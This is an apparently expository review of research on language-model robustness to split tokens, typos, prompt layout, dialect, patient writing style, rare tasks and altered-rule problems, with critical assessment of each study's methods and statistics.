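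They locate this lexicon in the feedforward networks. To test this, they split words such as *eating* into *eat* and *ing* and cancelled the few feedforward updates that matched the whole word. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Cancelling the same number of random updates, a kind of control that the deletion experiment lacked, had almost no effect. They also asked Llama for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It got 88% right with no updates cancelled, 74% with random updates cancelled and 41% with the updates matching the country's name cancelled.

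Models assemble longer words in stages. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) give the example of *Layla*, which the model receives as the tokens *L*, *ay* and *la*. They could read *Lay* from the second token after the first layer, and the whole name from the last token at the fifth. They found prefixes building up this way in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

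### Why some splits work and others fail

Whether a model recovers a word from its pieces often depends on where the word is split. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) ran thousands of English words through Llama-2-7B, once as a single token and once in two pieces, and compared the hidden states in the model's late layers. When they split *advanced* into *ad* and *vanced*, the model's predictions for the next token were almost the same as for the whole word. When they split it into *advance* and *d*, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*. The model's top prediction matched the whole word's 78% of the time among the fifth of splits whose hidden states were closest to the whole word's, and 24% of the time among the most distant fifth.

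To find which parts of the model join the tokens, Busigin and Pinter paired a split that worked, *po* + *or*, with one that failed, *err* + *or*. Both splits end in the same token. They copied the output of attention in the model's second layer from the run on *poor* into the run on *error*. This change alone closed 53% of the gap between the failed run's final state and a successful representation of *poor*.

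For pairs with the same first token, such as *fo* + *lder*, which works, and *fo* + *od*, which fails, copying attention had almost no effect, but copying the output of the feedforward network closed 53% of the gap. Attention evidently carries information about the first token to the last one, and the feedforward network combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all 12 models they tested, always in roughly the first third of the layers.

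They disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about whether the network looks words up. When they gradually scaled the feedforward output up or down, the quality of the result changed smoothly, without a threshold. They conclude that the network doesn't retrieve stored entries. This inference is doubtful, since scaling down a retrieved entry would also have a gradual effect. Kaplan and colleagues describe the lexicon as "soft", with several stored vectors combining to form a word.

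A simple linear test on the hidden state after the third layer, early in the model, ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time for words within sentences. A developer could in principle use such a test to detect a misread word before the model starts to answer.

### Neurons that respond to typos

Words with typos are harder to recover than correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens. Kaplan and colleagues recovered 93.2% of artificially split words from at least one layer of Llama-2-7B, but only 66% of words in which they had swapped, deleted or inserted a letter.

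In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that handle typos. They asked models to name the word that fits a definition, such as *cygnet* for "a young swan". Each definition came in three versions: the original, one with a random letter or digit inserted into important words ("a youneg s5wan"), and one with the correct spelling but with those words split into as many tokens as the typos produced. They defined "typo neurons" as the 0.5% of neurons whose activity on the typo version most exceeded their activity on both other versions. This separates the effect of the inserted characters from the effect of splitting words into more tokens.

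In the Llama and Qwen models, many of these neurons are in the last layers, while the larger Gemma models have most of them in the first layers. All the models also have many in the middle layers, which draw on the wider context. To test what the neurons do, Tsuji and colleagues switched them off in Gemma and compared the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Gemma 2 | Clean text: random off | Clean text: typo neurons off | Typos: random off | Typos: typo neurons off |
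|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 98% | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| 9B | 99% | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| 27B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons lowers the smallest model's score by 14 points more than switching off random neurons does, both on text with typos and on clean text. The drops on the two kinds of text are also nearly equal in the larger models. These neurons matter for understanding definitions in general, and nothing in the table suggests that they specialise in repairing typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish neurons that correct an error from neurons that the error has disturbed.

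Some attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer, spread their attention more widely when the text contained a typo, which would fit a search for clues in the context. In the two larger Gemma models, however, switching off random heads did more damage than switching off these heads, so their contribution to handling typos is probably small.

### Rewriting noisy text

Some models write out a clean copy of a noisy problem before solving it. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied how models produce this copy in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, another version of the paper on invisible characters. Given *t*, *h* and *e* with noise in between, the model wrote *the* as one token. The researchers had at first expected models to skip each invisible character and copy each letter, as a program would. The model continued to write whole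 words or large pieces even when the example in the prompt had its answer in single letters.

Zhuo and colleagues infer that the model has already understood the text by the time it starts to copy. Whole-word output is only weak evidence for this, because a model trained on canonical tokens will strongly prefer to write them however it worked out the word. The effect of length is stronger evidence. The model's hidden states for a noisy problem became less similar to those for the clean version as the problem went on, whereas a rule for skipping characters should work equally well throughout a text. Zhuo and colleagues also found attention heads that focus mainly on the real letters. When the text was clean and only the tokenisation was odd, models didn't mention the tokenisation or write out a normal version, so any repair happened in the hidden states.

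### Reading a word and knowing its letters

Recovering a word gives a model access to its meaning, but answering questions about spelling requires knowing its letters. Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested seven models on four spelling tasks in *CharBench*, using strings of 4 to 10 characters.

| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often a letter occurs | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% |
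| Find a letter's first position | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position | 32.4% | 63.1% |
| All four | 50.3% | 70.7% |

The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with success at counting a given letter. Longer words and higher counts were harder. Token length mattered more for finding a letter's position, with more errors when the letter was in a longer token. Tokenisation thus seems to obscure a letter's position more than its count.

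*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examined how models with two to nine billion parameters count letters internally. The models had to answer immediately, and the correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Most models did little better than chance. Yet in most layers, simple classifiers could read the correct count from the hidden state at the end of the word more than 80% of the time, even for words they had not been trained on. In the last layers, the models shifted probability towards a stock answer, which for Qwen2.5-3B was almost always 1.

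Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right count and then suppress it. The classifier results support a weaker claim, that the hidden state contains enough information to work out the count. The classifiers learned to extract the count by training on thousands of labelled words, and the models may have no procedure for extracting it themselves.

Word recovery may make letters harder for a model to use. Busigin and Pinter cite a 2024 study by Feucht and colleagues in which, in the early layers, the last token of a split word lost information about the tokens before it. If letters merge into a word in the same way, that would help explain why Zheng and colleagues' Llama model did worse on CUTE's letter and word puzzles when it received them as single letters.

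The CharBench scores come from models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which are several generations behind the current ones. The evidence for newer models is only anecdotal. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 could count the *r*'s in "strawberry" but still made mistakes on slight variations of the question. A Gemini model answered incorrectly after an extra *r* was added to the word, along with a distracting parenthesis. These examples come from deliberate attempts to cause errors, so they don't show how often the models fail. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question, which would make a correct answer poor evidence of a general ability to count letters.

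### Words the model never learned

If models read broken text by rebuilding words they know, they should fail to recover words and characters they never learned in any form. The closest test is Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with words of several tokens, in which 22.6% of the words were not recovered from any layer. The researchers suggest these words may be missing from the model's inner lexicon. In the experiment with nonwords, the real words that the classifier mistook for gibberish were often rare or complex, such as *Unitarianism*. Both results fit the prediction, but Kaplan and colleagues did not count how often the words appeared in the training data. A word could also fail the repetition test because the model represents it in a form that the new prompt cannot use.

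Mehta and colleagues tested this indirectly across languages. They added whole words to the vocabulary of a Qwen3 model and built each new embedding from the hidden state in which the model had recovered the word. After briefly training the embeddings, they compared the results with those of a simpler method that averages the embeddings of the word's pieces. The recovered states worked better for most languages in non-Latin scripts, with gains of about 20 points in several. They worked poorly in languages that Qwen does not officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic.

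Splitting words into more tokens cannot explain this contrast. Odia, which Qwen supports, needs about ten times as many tokens as English and more than Amharic, yet its recovered words still made good embeddings. Exposure in training is a better explanation, and Mehta and colleagues also suggest that the hidden states are weaker in languages the model was not explicitly trained on. However, several unsupported languages use the Latin script, where averaging the pieces worked best in any case. The scores also measure how well the altered model classifies topics and answers questions, which is only indirect evidence of whether it recovered the words.

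A direct test would use a model with a searchable training corpus, such as OLMo, and compare recovery for words that occur in the corpus thousands of times, a few times and never. Testing characters would need a different measure, because the recovery score depends on a word's canonical token, and a Hebrew word with all its vowel signs rarely has one. Researchers could instead check whether the hidden state at the end of the word with vowel signs matches that of the same word without them.

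## Wider brittleness: format, dialect and register

Text can be unlike a model's training data even when all its words and characters are common. A prompt may have a colon instead of a space, a maths problem may follow the grammar of a dialect, or a patient may describe a symptom entirely in lower case. Informal English is plentiful on the web, so a lack of pre-training data is a less obvious explanation for these failures than it was for failures on Hebrew vowel signs.

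### Colons, spaces and capitals

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much accuracy depends on the layout of a prompt. They treated a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. They used rules to generate equivalent layouts that varied the separators, spacing, capitalisation of descriptors and numbering of options, but kept the same words in the same order. They also used rules to exclude layouts that people were unlikely to choose.

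"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using 10 randomly chosen prompt layouts per task and one or five solved examples. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points for Llama-2-13B. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

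That task was to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype, so random guessing would score about 25%. A model that merely failed to read the passages should not score as low as 4.3%. The layout may instead have pushed it towards one label that was rarely correct.

The spread is the difference between the best and worst layouts' scores, so it grows as researchers try more layouts. Sclar and colleagues also searched 320 layouts per task, using an algorithm that concentrates its test questions on the layouts that look best or worst so far. The median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for Llama-2-70B. Most layouts a user might choose would score somewhere between the best and the worst.

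Layouts that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. If models did badly on some layouts because those layouts are rare on the web, models trained on similar web text should tend to do badly on the same ones. The weak agreement between models suggests that rarity is not the main cause.

### Rigid scoring

Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways, by taking the permitted answer with the highest probability and by checking whether the model's output began with the expected answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid methods like these create much of the apparent sensitivity. For example, a program that expects a reply to begin with "B" will reject "The correct choice is B".

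They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the written answers were correct. The most striking result was for Gemma-2-9B on the harder ARC science questions. When answers were scored by the probability of each option, its accuracy ranged from 25%, which is chance, to 90%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers. On maths problems, where the ordinary scoring program already recognised equivalent answers, the judge barely changed the models' ranking.

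For multiple-choice questions, the two methods differ in more than scoring, because the judge assesses the model's written answer, whereas the older method compares probabilities before the model writes anything.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. Among the 50 questions people checked from each benchmark, 27% had a correct answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. The share was 48% for GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. These changes largely cancelled out in the averages, and many may involve questions on which the model was already unsure.

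Hua and colleagues did not test base models, which made up most of the 2023 study, so some of the large spreads in Llama-2's accuracy may have been real. For instruction-tuned models, layout seems to affect average accuracy much less than the earlier figures suggested.

### One question in four forms

Changing the type of question alters it more than changing its layout. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions. GLM4-9B, an open model, could answer 76.7% of the test questions in at least one form but only 12.1% in all four. Fine-tuning on all four forms raised these figures to 92.2% and 19.6%. Extra training on multiple-choice questions alone left the share it could answer in all four forms at 12.1%.

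The gap between the two figures makes the model look more inconsistent than it is. Guessing gets half the true/false versions right, which inflates the first figure, and recalling an answer is harder than recognising it in a list. Before fine-tuning, the model got 24.8% of the fill-in-the-blank versions right, so it could get no more than 24.8% right in all four forms. It reached about half of that limit, and 60% of the higher limit after fine-tuning.

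The control with extra multiple-choice questions shows that both the variety and the amount of later training matter. However, fine-tuning on all four forms added at most 1.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks.

### Problems rewritten in dialect

A dialect changes grammar and phrasing throughout a text. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in logic, maths, programming and planning. Other people then checked that the rewrites kept the essential information. The table shows accuracy for some of the models tested.

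| Model | Standard English | African American English | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 10% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | 29% |

Across 13 models without step-by-step prompts, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. o1, the only one trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drop in accuracy of those in the table.

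About four fifths of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy came from 240 planning problems, on which it fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When Lin and colleagues told the model to think step by step, it solved 66.2% of the dialect versions, so it must have been able to understand many of the problems it had failed. The dialect may have made it less likely to write out its working unprompted. The same instruction did not help the older GPT-4, whose overall drop grew from 6.7 to 11.5 points.

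The rewriting also made the problems more conversational. Lin and colleagues found that inserting dialect features into standard text hurt model performance less than human rewriting did, and they think conversational habits explain part of the difference. To separate the effects of dialect and informality, they would also need versions in equally conversational standard English.

### Dialect by rule

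Rule-based programs can produce far more text than human writers can. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a program that applies documented grammatical features of six varieties of English. For example, it turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". The study changed only the questions and left the answers and supporting passages in standard English. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy for the three varieties in which the program altered nearly all the questions.

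| Variety | BoolQ (yes or no) | SciQ (science) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 87.7% | 97.7% | 71.5% |
| African American | 85.8% | 97.0% | 69.2% |
| Indian | 85.4% | 96.5% | 68.8% |
| Singaporean | 84.6% | 96.1% | 68.7% |

These losses are small, but Pan and colleagues report reductions of up to about 20%. The larger figures come from counting only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. This can be misleading because it leaves out wrong answers that become right, so even a harmless rewording would seem to lower accuracy. Gemma-2B, for example, scored 34.1% on MMLU in both standard and Singaporean English, yet by this method it lost 21.6%.

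Pan and colleagues examined three dialect rules: leaving out *is* or *are* before a noun, using *it* where standard English has *there*, and replacing *you* with *y'all*. Each rule accounted for at least 45% of the performance loss caused by the full dialect on the questions that rule could alter.

They also measured how predictable the text was to a model trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Singaporean English was the least predictable and generally caused the largest losses, which fits the explanation that models do worse on rarer text. But the program is designed to overuse uncommon features, so some of its sentences may be rarer than anything a speaker of the dialect would write.

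### How much dialect the training text contains

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search 12 open pre-training corpora for African American English. It labelled 0.12% of the documents in Dolma, which was used to train the first OLMo models, as African American English, and 0.007% of those in RedPajama. The share was lowest, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

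African American English is scarce in pre-training data partly because of filtering. A banned-word filter removed over a third of the documents in this dialect from C4, a web corpus. Of 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, 13 were more likely to discard African American English than mainstream English.

A small share of a huge corpus can still be a lot of text. Dolma contains about 3.1 million documents matched to the dialect. Many are probably false matches, because native speakers who checked a sample from C4 found features of the dialect in fewer than half the texts. Even if only a third of the Dolma matches were genuine, a model trained on Dolma would have processed about a million documents in the dialect.

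The kind of text may matter more than the amount. At least 12% of the C4 documents overlap with hip hop lyrics. The annotators thought 51% of the texts in which they found dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be by a human. Models have therefore been trained on the dialect's grammar, and on programming requests and planning problems, but probably on far fewer such tasks phrased in the dialect, and perhaps almost none.

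### Understanding a writer and treating writers equally

A model can understand a dialect and still respond differently to the people who use it. Problems with a known answer mainly test understanding. To detect unequal treatment, researchers have to compare responses to messages that differ only in style, including in tasks with no single right answer.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) tested recognition and use of the dialect separately. To test recognition, they asked models whether each of 100 excerpts from recorded interviews contained any of five grammatical features, such as the *be* in "he be walking to school", which marks a habit. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 98% of the features, and 85% of the ones it reported were present. Without reasoning, it found 91%, but only 57%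 of its reports were correct. The prompts explained each feature, so these results show that the model could spot the grammar when given an explanation, but not whether it could understand it unaided.

The models also continued the conversations, using the dialect much less than the human speakers had. Gemini with reasoning was the best at recognising the dialect but used it least. This may not be a fault, since De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots lower the more dialect features the chatbots used.

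Some work looks directly for dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is about models that convert the dialect to standard English without being asked, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) is about bias that grows when a model compares two varieties directly. Models' safety training also sometimes carries over to unusual spellings less well than their comprehension does.

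### Medical advice and writing style

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied whether a patient's writing style changes the advice a model gives. They took 61 cancer cases with a patient's question and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each in nine ways. Simple programs added typos, extra whitespace or exclamation marks, or changed the letter case. Llama-3-8B rewrote messages to sound more uncertain or more colourful, with words like "wow" and "really", and swapped or removed the patient's gender.

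GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message three times. Llama-3-8B then recorded whether the replies recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other medical resource. A model may answer the same message differently each time, so the table gives increases over that variation, in percentage points. The last column covers replies that switched to managing at home when clinicians' answers called for more care.

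| Change to the message | Advice on self-management changed | Wrongly switched to self-management |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Advice on whether to see a clinician changed less, by 2.8 points on average. Overall accuracy did not fall, so improvements elsewhere must have offset the new errors.

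Different advice may be reasonable when a patient sounds uncertain, because "I think I maybe had chest pain" is weaker evidence than a definite report. Extra whitespace and lower case don't justify a change in advice.

These results may arise because the models learned too much from informal text, for example that casual messages tend to describe less serious problems. Gourabathina and colleagues did not test this explanation. A failure to read the text seems unlikely. Lower case leaves every word intact, yet it led to more wrong advice to stay at home than typos did, although the margins of error overlap. Such text is also unlikely to be missing from pre-training, because Reddit is full of lower case, typos and exclamation marks.

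The scoring could also contribute. If an informal message gets an informal reply, the small model that labels the replies may mislabel some of them. Gourabathina and colleagues checked its labels by hand but list the use of this model among the study's limitations.

In a second experiment, models had to diagnose 1,333 exam-style cases. Every change lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, whether the case was a written summary or a conversation. It is odd that exclamation marks, capitals and a change of gender all had about the same effect. Something common to all the altered runs might be responsible, and running the unaltered cases again would help to rule this out.

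### Comparing models with medical students

Doctors may also react to style. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked four models and 36 medical students similar questions, using 800 versions of clinical cases. They report that changes in gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students', but that the students were more affected than the models when GPT-4 had turned a case into a conversation or a summary.

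The evidence for the first finding is weaker than it seems. The study measured consistency with mutual information, which is high when the decision on the original case predicts the decision on the altered one. But mutual information also depends on how much decisions vary from case to case. A model that recommends against self-management for every patient, before and after the change, is perfectly consistent but scores zero. The models in this study almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so their scores had to be low. A bias in the other direction lowered the students' scores, because no student saw two versions of the same case and ordinary disagreement between students counted as inconsistency.

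### Later training on tidy prompts

If pre-training data already includes informal text and dialect, the weakness may come from later stages of training. Instruction tuning uses far less text than pre-training, and developers may write most of it in careful standard English. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test medical models on exam questions, although the models' actual uses are very different. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which instruction-tuned models favored mainstream continuations even after text in African American English.

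This explanation is less convincing for layout because, as Hua and colleagues point out, well-known instruction-tuning collections already contain many different prompt templates. It remains plausible for dialect, but none of these experiments compares a base model with its tuned version on the same pairs of standard and dialect problems, so they cannot show whether instruction tuning widens or narrows the gap.

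### Real users

Most of this evidence comes from text that researchers altered or commissioned, but Ganesh and colleagues also tested their 41 small models on real queries to three Indian online businesses, which sell health supplements, fantasy cricket games and mattresses. The models had to assign each query to one of 20 to 53 categories. Average accuracy was 30% to 38%, compared with 47% on CLINC150, a standard benchmark with 150 categories.

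Real queries were harder even with fewer categories to choose from, but informal writing may not be the reason. Ganesh and colleagues cite earlier work in which clearer category names helped most on the cricket queries, the hardest of the three sets. Unclear categories also caused errors in their voice-assistant test, where the most common mistake for 21 of the 41 models was confusing "play music" with "music query". The effect of informal writing is also hard to isolate in logs from real services, because badly spelt messages may be shorter or vaguer than well-spelt ones. Researchers could isolate it by having people rewrite real messages in standard English and comparing the models' replies to both versions.

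In a University of Oxford study, people who used language models for medical advice made no better decisions than people who relied on online searches or their own judgement. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and the replies mixed good recommendations with poor ones. These reported difficulties had little to do with spelling or dialect.

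## Wider brittleness: rare tasks and unlikely answers

A model can fail on a request made up of familiar words because the task is rare in its training data, or because the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. For example, sorting a list into reverse alphabetical order involves only ordinary words, but people write about alphabetical order far more often.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted failures of this kind in *Embers of Autoregression*. Models are pre-trained by autoregression, which means predicting each word from the words before it. They argued that this training should affect models even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. A model should make more errors when the task is rare, when the correct output is improbable and, to a lesser degree, when the input is improbable. They claim only that such cases are harder for models, not impossible.

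### Why probability should matter

The prediction about tasks is simple: a model gets more practice at common tasks. The prediction about outputs rests on Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of an output is proportional to a product:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output) measures how well the input fits a proposed output, and P(output) is how likely that output is as a piece of text. If a task has only one correct answer, P(input | output) should be zero for every other answer, and P(output) should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. Suppose a model is decoding a word, and its estimate of P(input | output) is 50 times higher for the right answer than for a wrong one. If the wrong word is 100 times more common, the product of the two probabilities is twice as high for the wrong word.

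McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that models actually do so. They expected input probability to matter less because it has an effect only when a task depends on experience with particular words.

### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, *cat* becomes *dbu*. There are 25 possible shifts, and the same procedure decodes them all. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are common on the web because 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

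McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences from news articles written in a shift cipher, telling it which shift to use and showing it an example. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. With every other shift, including 2, it got less than 3% right. A shift of 2 can't be inherently harder than both 1 and 3, so the natural explanation is that the training data contained more examples of the shifts GPT-4 decoded well. However, 13 was by far the most common shift in the web corpus they searched, so frequency doesn't predict the exact order of the scores.

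To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers replaced some words in the news sentences with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens. They then shuffled the words in the altered sentences to make them even less probable, producing sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

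The wrong answers can be fluent. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 12, GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

When GPT-4 had to encode sentences instead, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. This smaller difference fits the prediction about inputs. But an improbable sentence also has an improbable coded form, so input and output probability change together in both directions, and these two tests can't fully separate their effects.

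Accuracy varied enormously between shifts, even though coded text looks like gibberish with any shift, so its unfamiliar form alone is unlikely to explain the errors. GPT-4 could also spell 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, which shows that it could identify the letters in its tokens. But a model that has seen many messages with a shift of 13 has had practice in reading those letter strings as well as in decoding them, so unfamiliar form may still contribute to the errors with other shifts.

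Other pairs of tasks avoid this problem because their inputs are ordinary words or numbers.

| Task | Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words | Alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | 80% | 32% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | From second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Convert to Pig Latin | Ending *-ay* | Invented ending *-uv* | 39% | 13% |
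| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no special use. The sorting task has a particularly good control, which is sorting numbers. The web corpus mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order only 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 got 82% right when it sorted numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not hard in itself.

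### A model trained to reason

GPT-4 answered these questions without being told to work step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

o1 had much less trouble with rare tasks. It formed 100% of acronyms correctly from first letters and 99.9% from second letters. It was still less accurate when the answer was improbable. In the cipher test, its accuracy fell from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable.

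Near-perfect scores can hide a remaining difficulty, so the follow-up made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. According to OpenAI's token counts, o1 also used far more hidden reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, despite equal accuracy. But in three of the five pairs of tasks, o1 used almost the same number for both tasks.

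Reasoning probably helps with rare tasks because it lets the model break them into common steps. The model still has to write out each step and the answer, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that it favours probable text when it does so. These scores are now dated, but a newer model that gets every answer right could still show the same effect in the number of reasoning tokens it uses.

### Familiar tasks with different rules

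In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks to create what they call counterfactual tasks. In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where 14 + 15 is 30 because the digits stop at 8. Other tasks involved a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and guitars with altered tuning. They argue that a model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well under the new rules as under the usual ones.

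A model might fail because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues asked easier questions that depended on the same rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual rules.

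This conclusion depends on the two versions being equally difficult. Base 9 uses the same carrying procedure as base 10, but anyone who has memorised sums in base 10 has to suppress them. People would also make more mistakes in base 9, but that wouldn't mean they can't add. The comprehension checks are also short, so a model may correctly give the number after 18 in base 9 and still revert to base 10 halfway through a sum.

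The evidence therefore supports an effect of practice more than a lack of reasoning ability. McCoy and colleagues regard counterfactual tasks as a special case of rare ones. Their own formulas show the same effect, even though none of them is the "default".

### Maths problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim that models repeat patterns instead of reasoning. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In a separate test (GSM-NoOp), they added a detail that should not affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 25 models they tested.

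| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. They also suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into that data.

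Most of the drops in the middle column are small, and the original score comes from only 100 questions. For a model that gets 88 of them right, the margin of error is about six points in either direction, as large as Phi-3.5-mini's drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact in their statistical test. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) allowed for its uncertainty and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. There was weak evidence of a general decline across the models as a group. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they don't adopt those assumptions.

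In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models, accounting for differences in difficulty between templates and for the template each original shares with its new versions. They found a significant change in eight models. They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. In one published template, the original problem had 62 toys, but the new versions had between 100 and 500. When they corrected for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

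When models wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. Some of the apparent reasoning failures were therefore probably arithmetic mistakes. The original explanation fits two models better, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, because their accuracy changed significantly only with the original prompt and larger numbers did not account for the change. A non-significant result in the other 12 models doesn't prove they were unaffected, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop.

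### Irrelevant details

The drops in accuracy on GSM-NoOp were statistically significant for all 25 models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total of 190, but o1-mini and a Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail mostly didn't help.

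*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) questions whether such details are really irrelevant. Apple, where the original researchers worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new distracting details. GPT-5.5 then judged which of the 945 details could not reasonably affect the answer, and kept only 117. One rejected detail mentioned a lower price from the month before, which a reader might take as the price to use.

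The replication tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the unfiltered details, accuracy dropped much as it had in the original paper. With the filtered details, it fell by two points at most, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o version tested was the one current when the original paper appeared, so its smaller drop must come from the choice of details, not from progress in AI.

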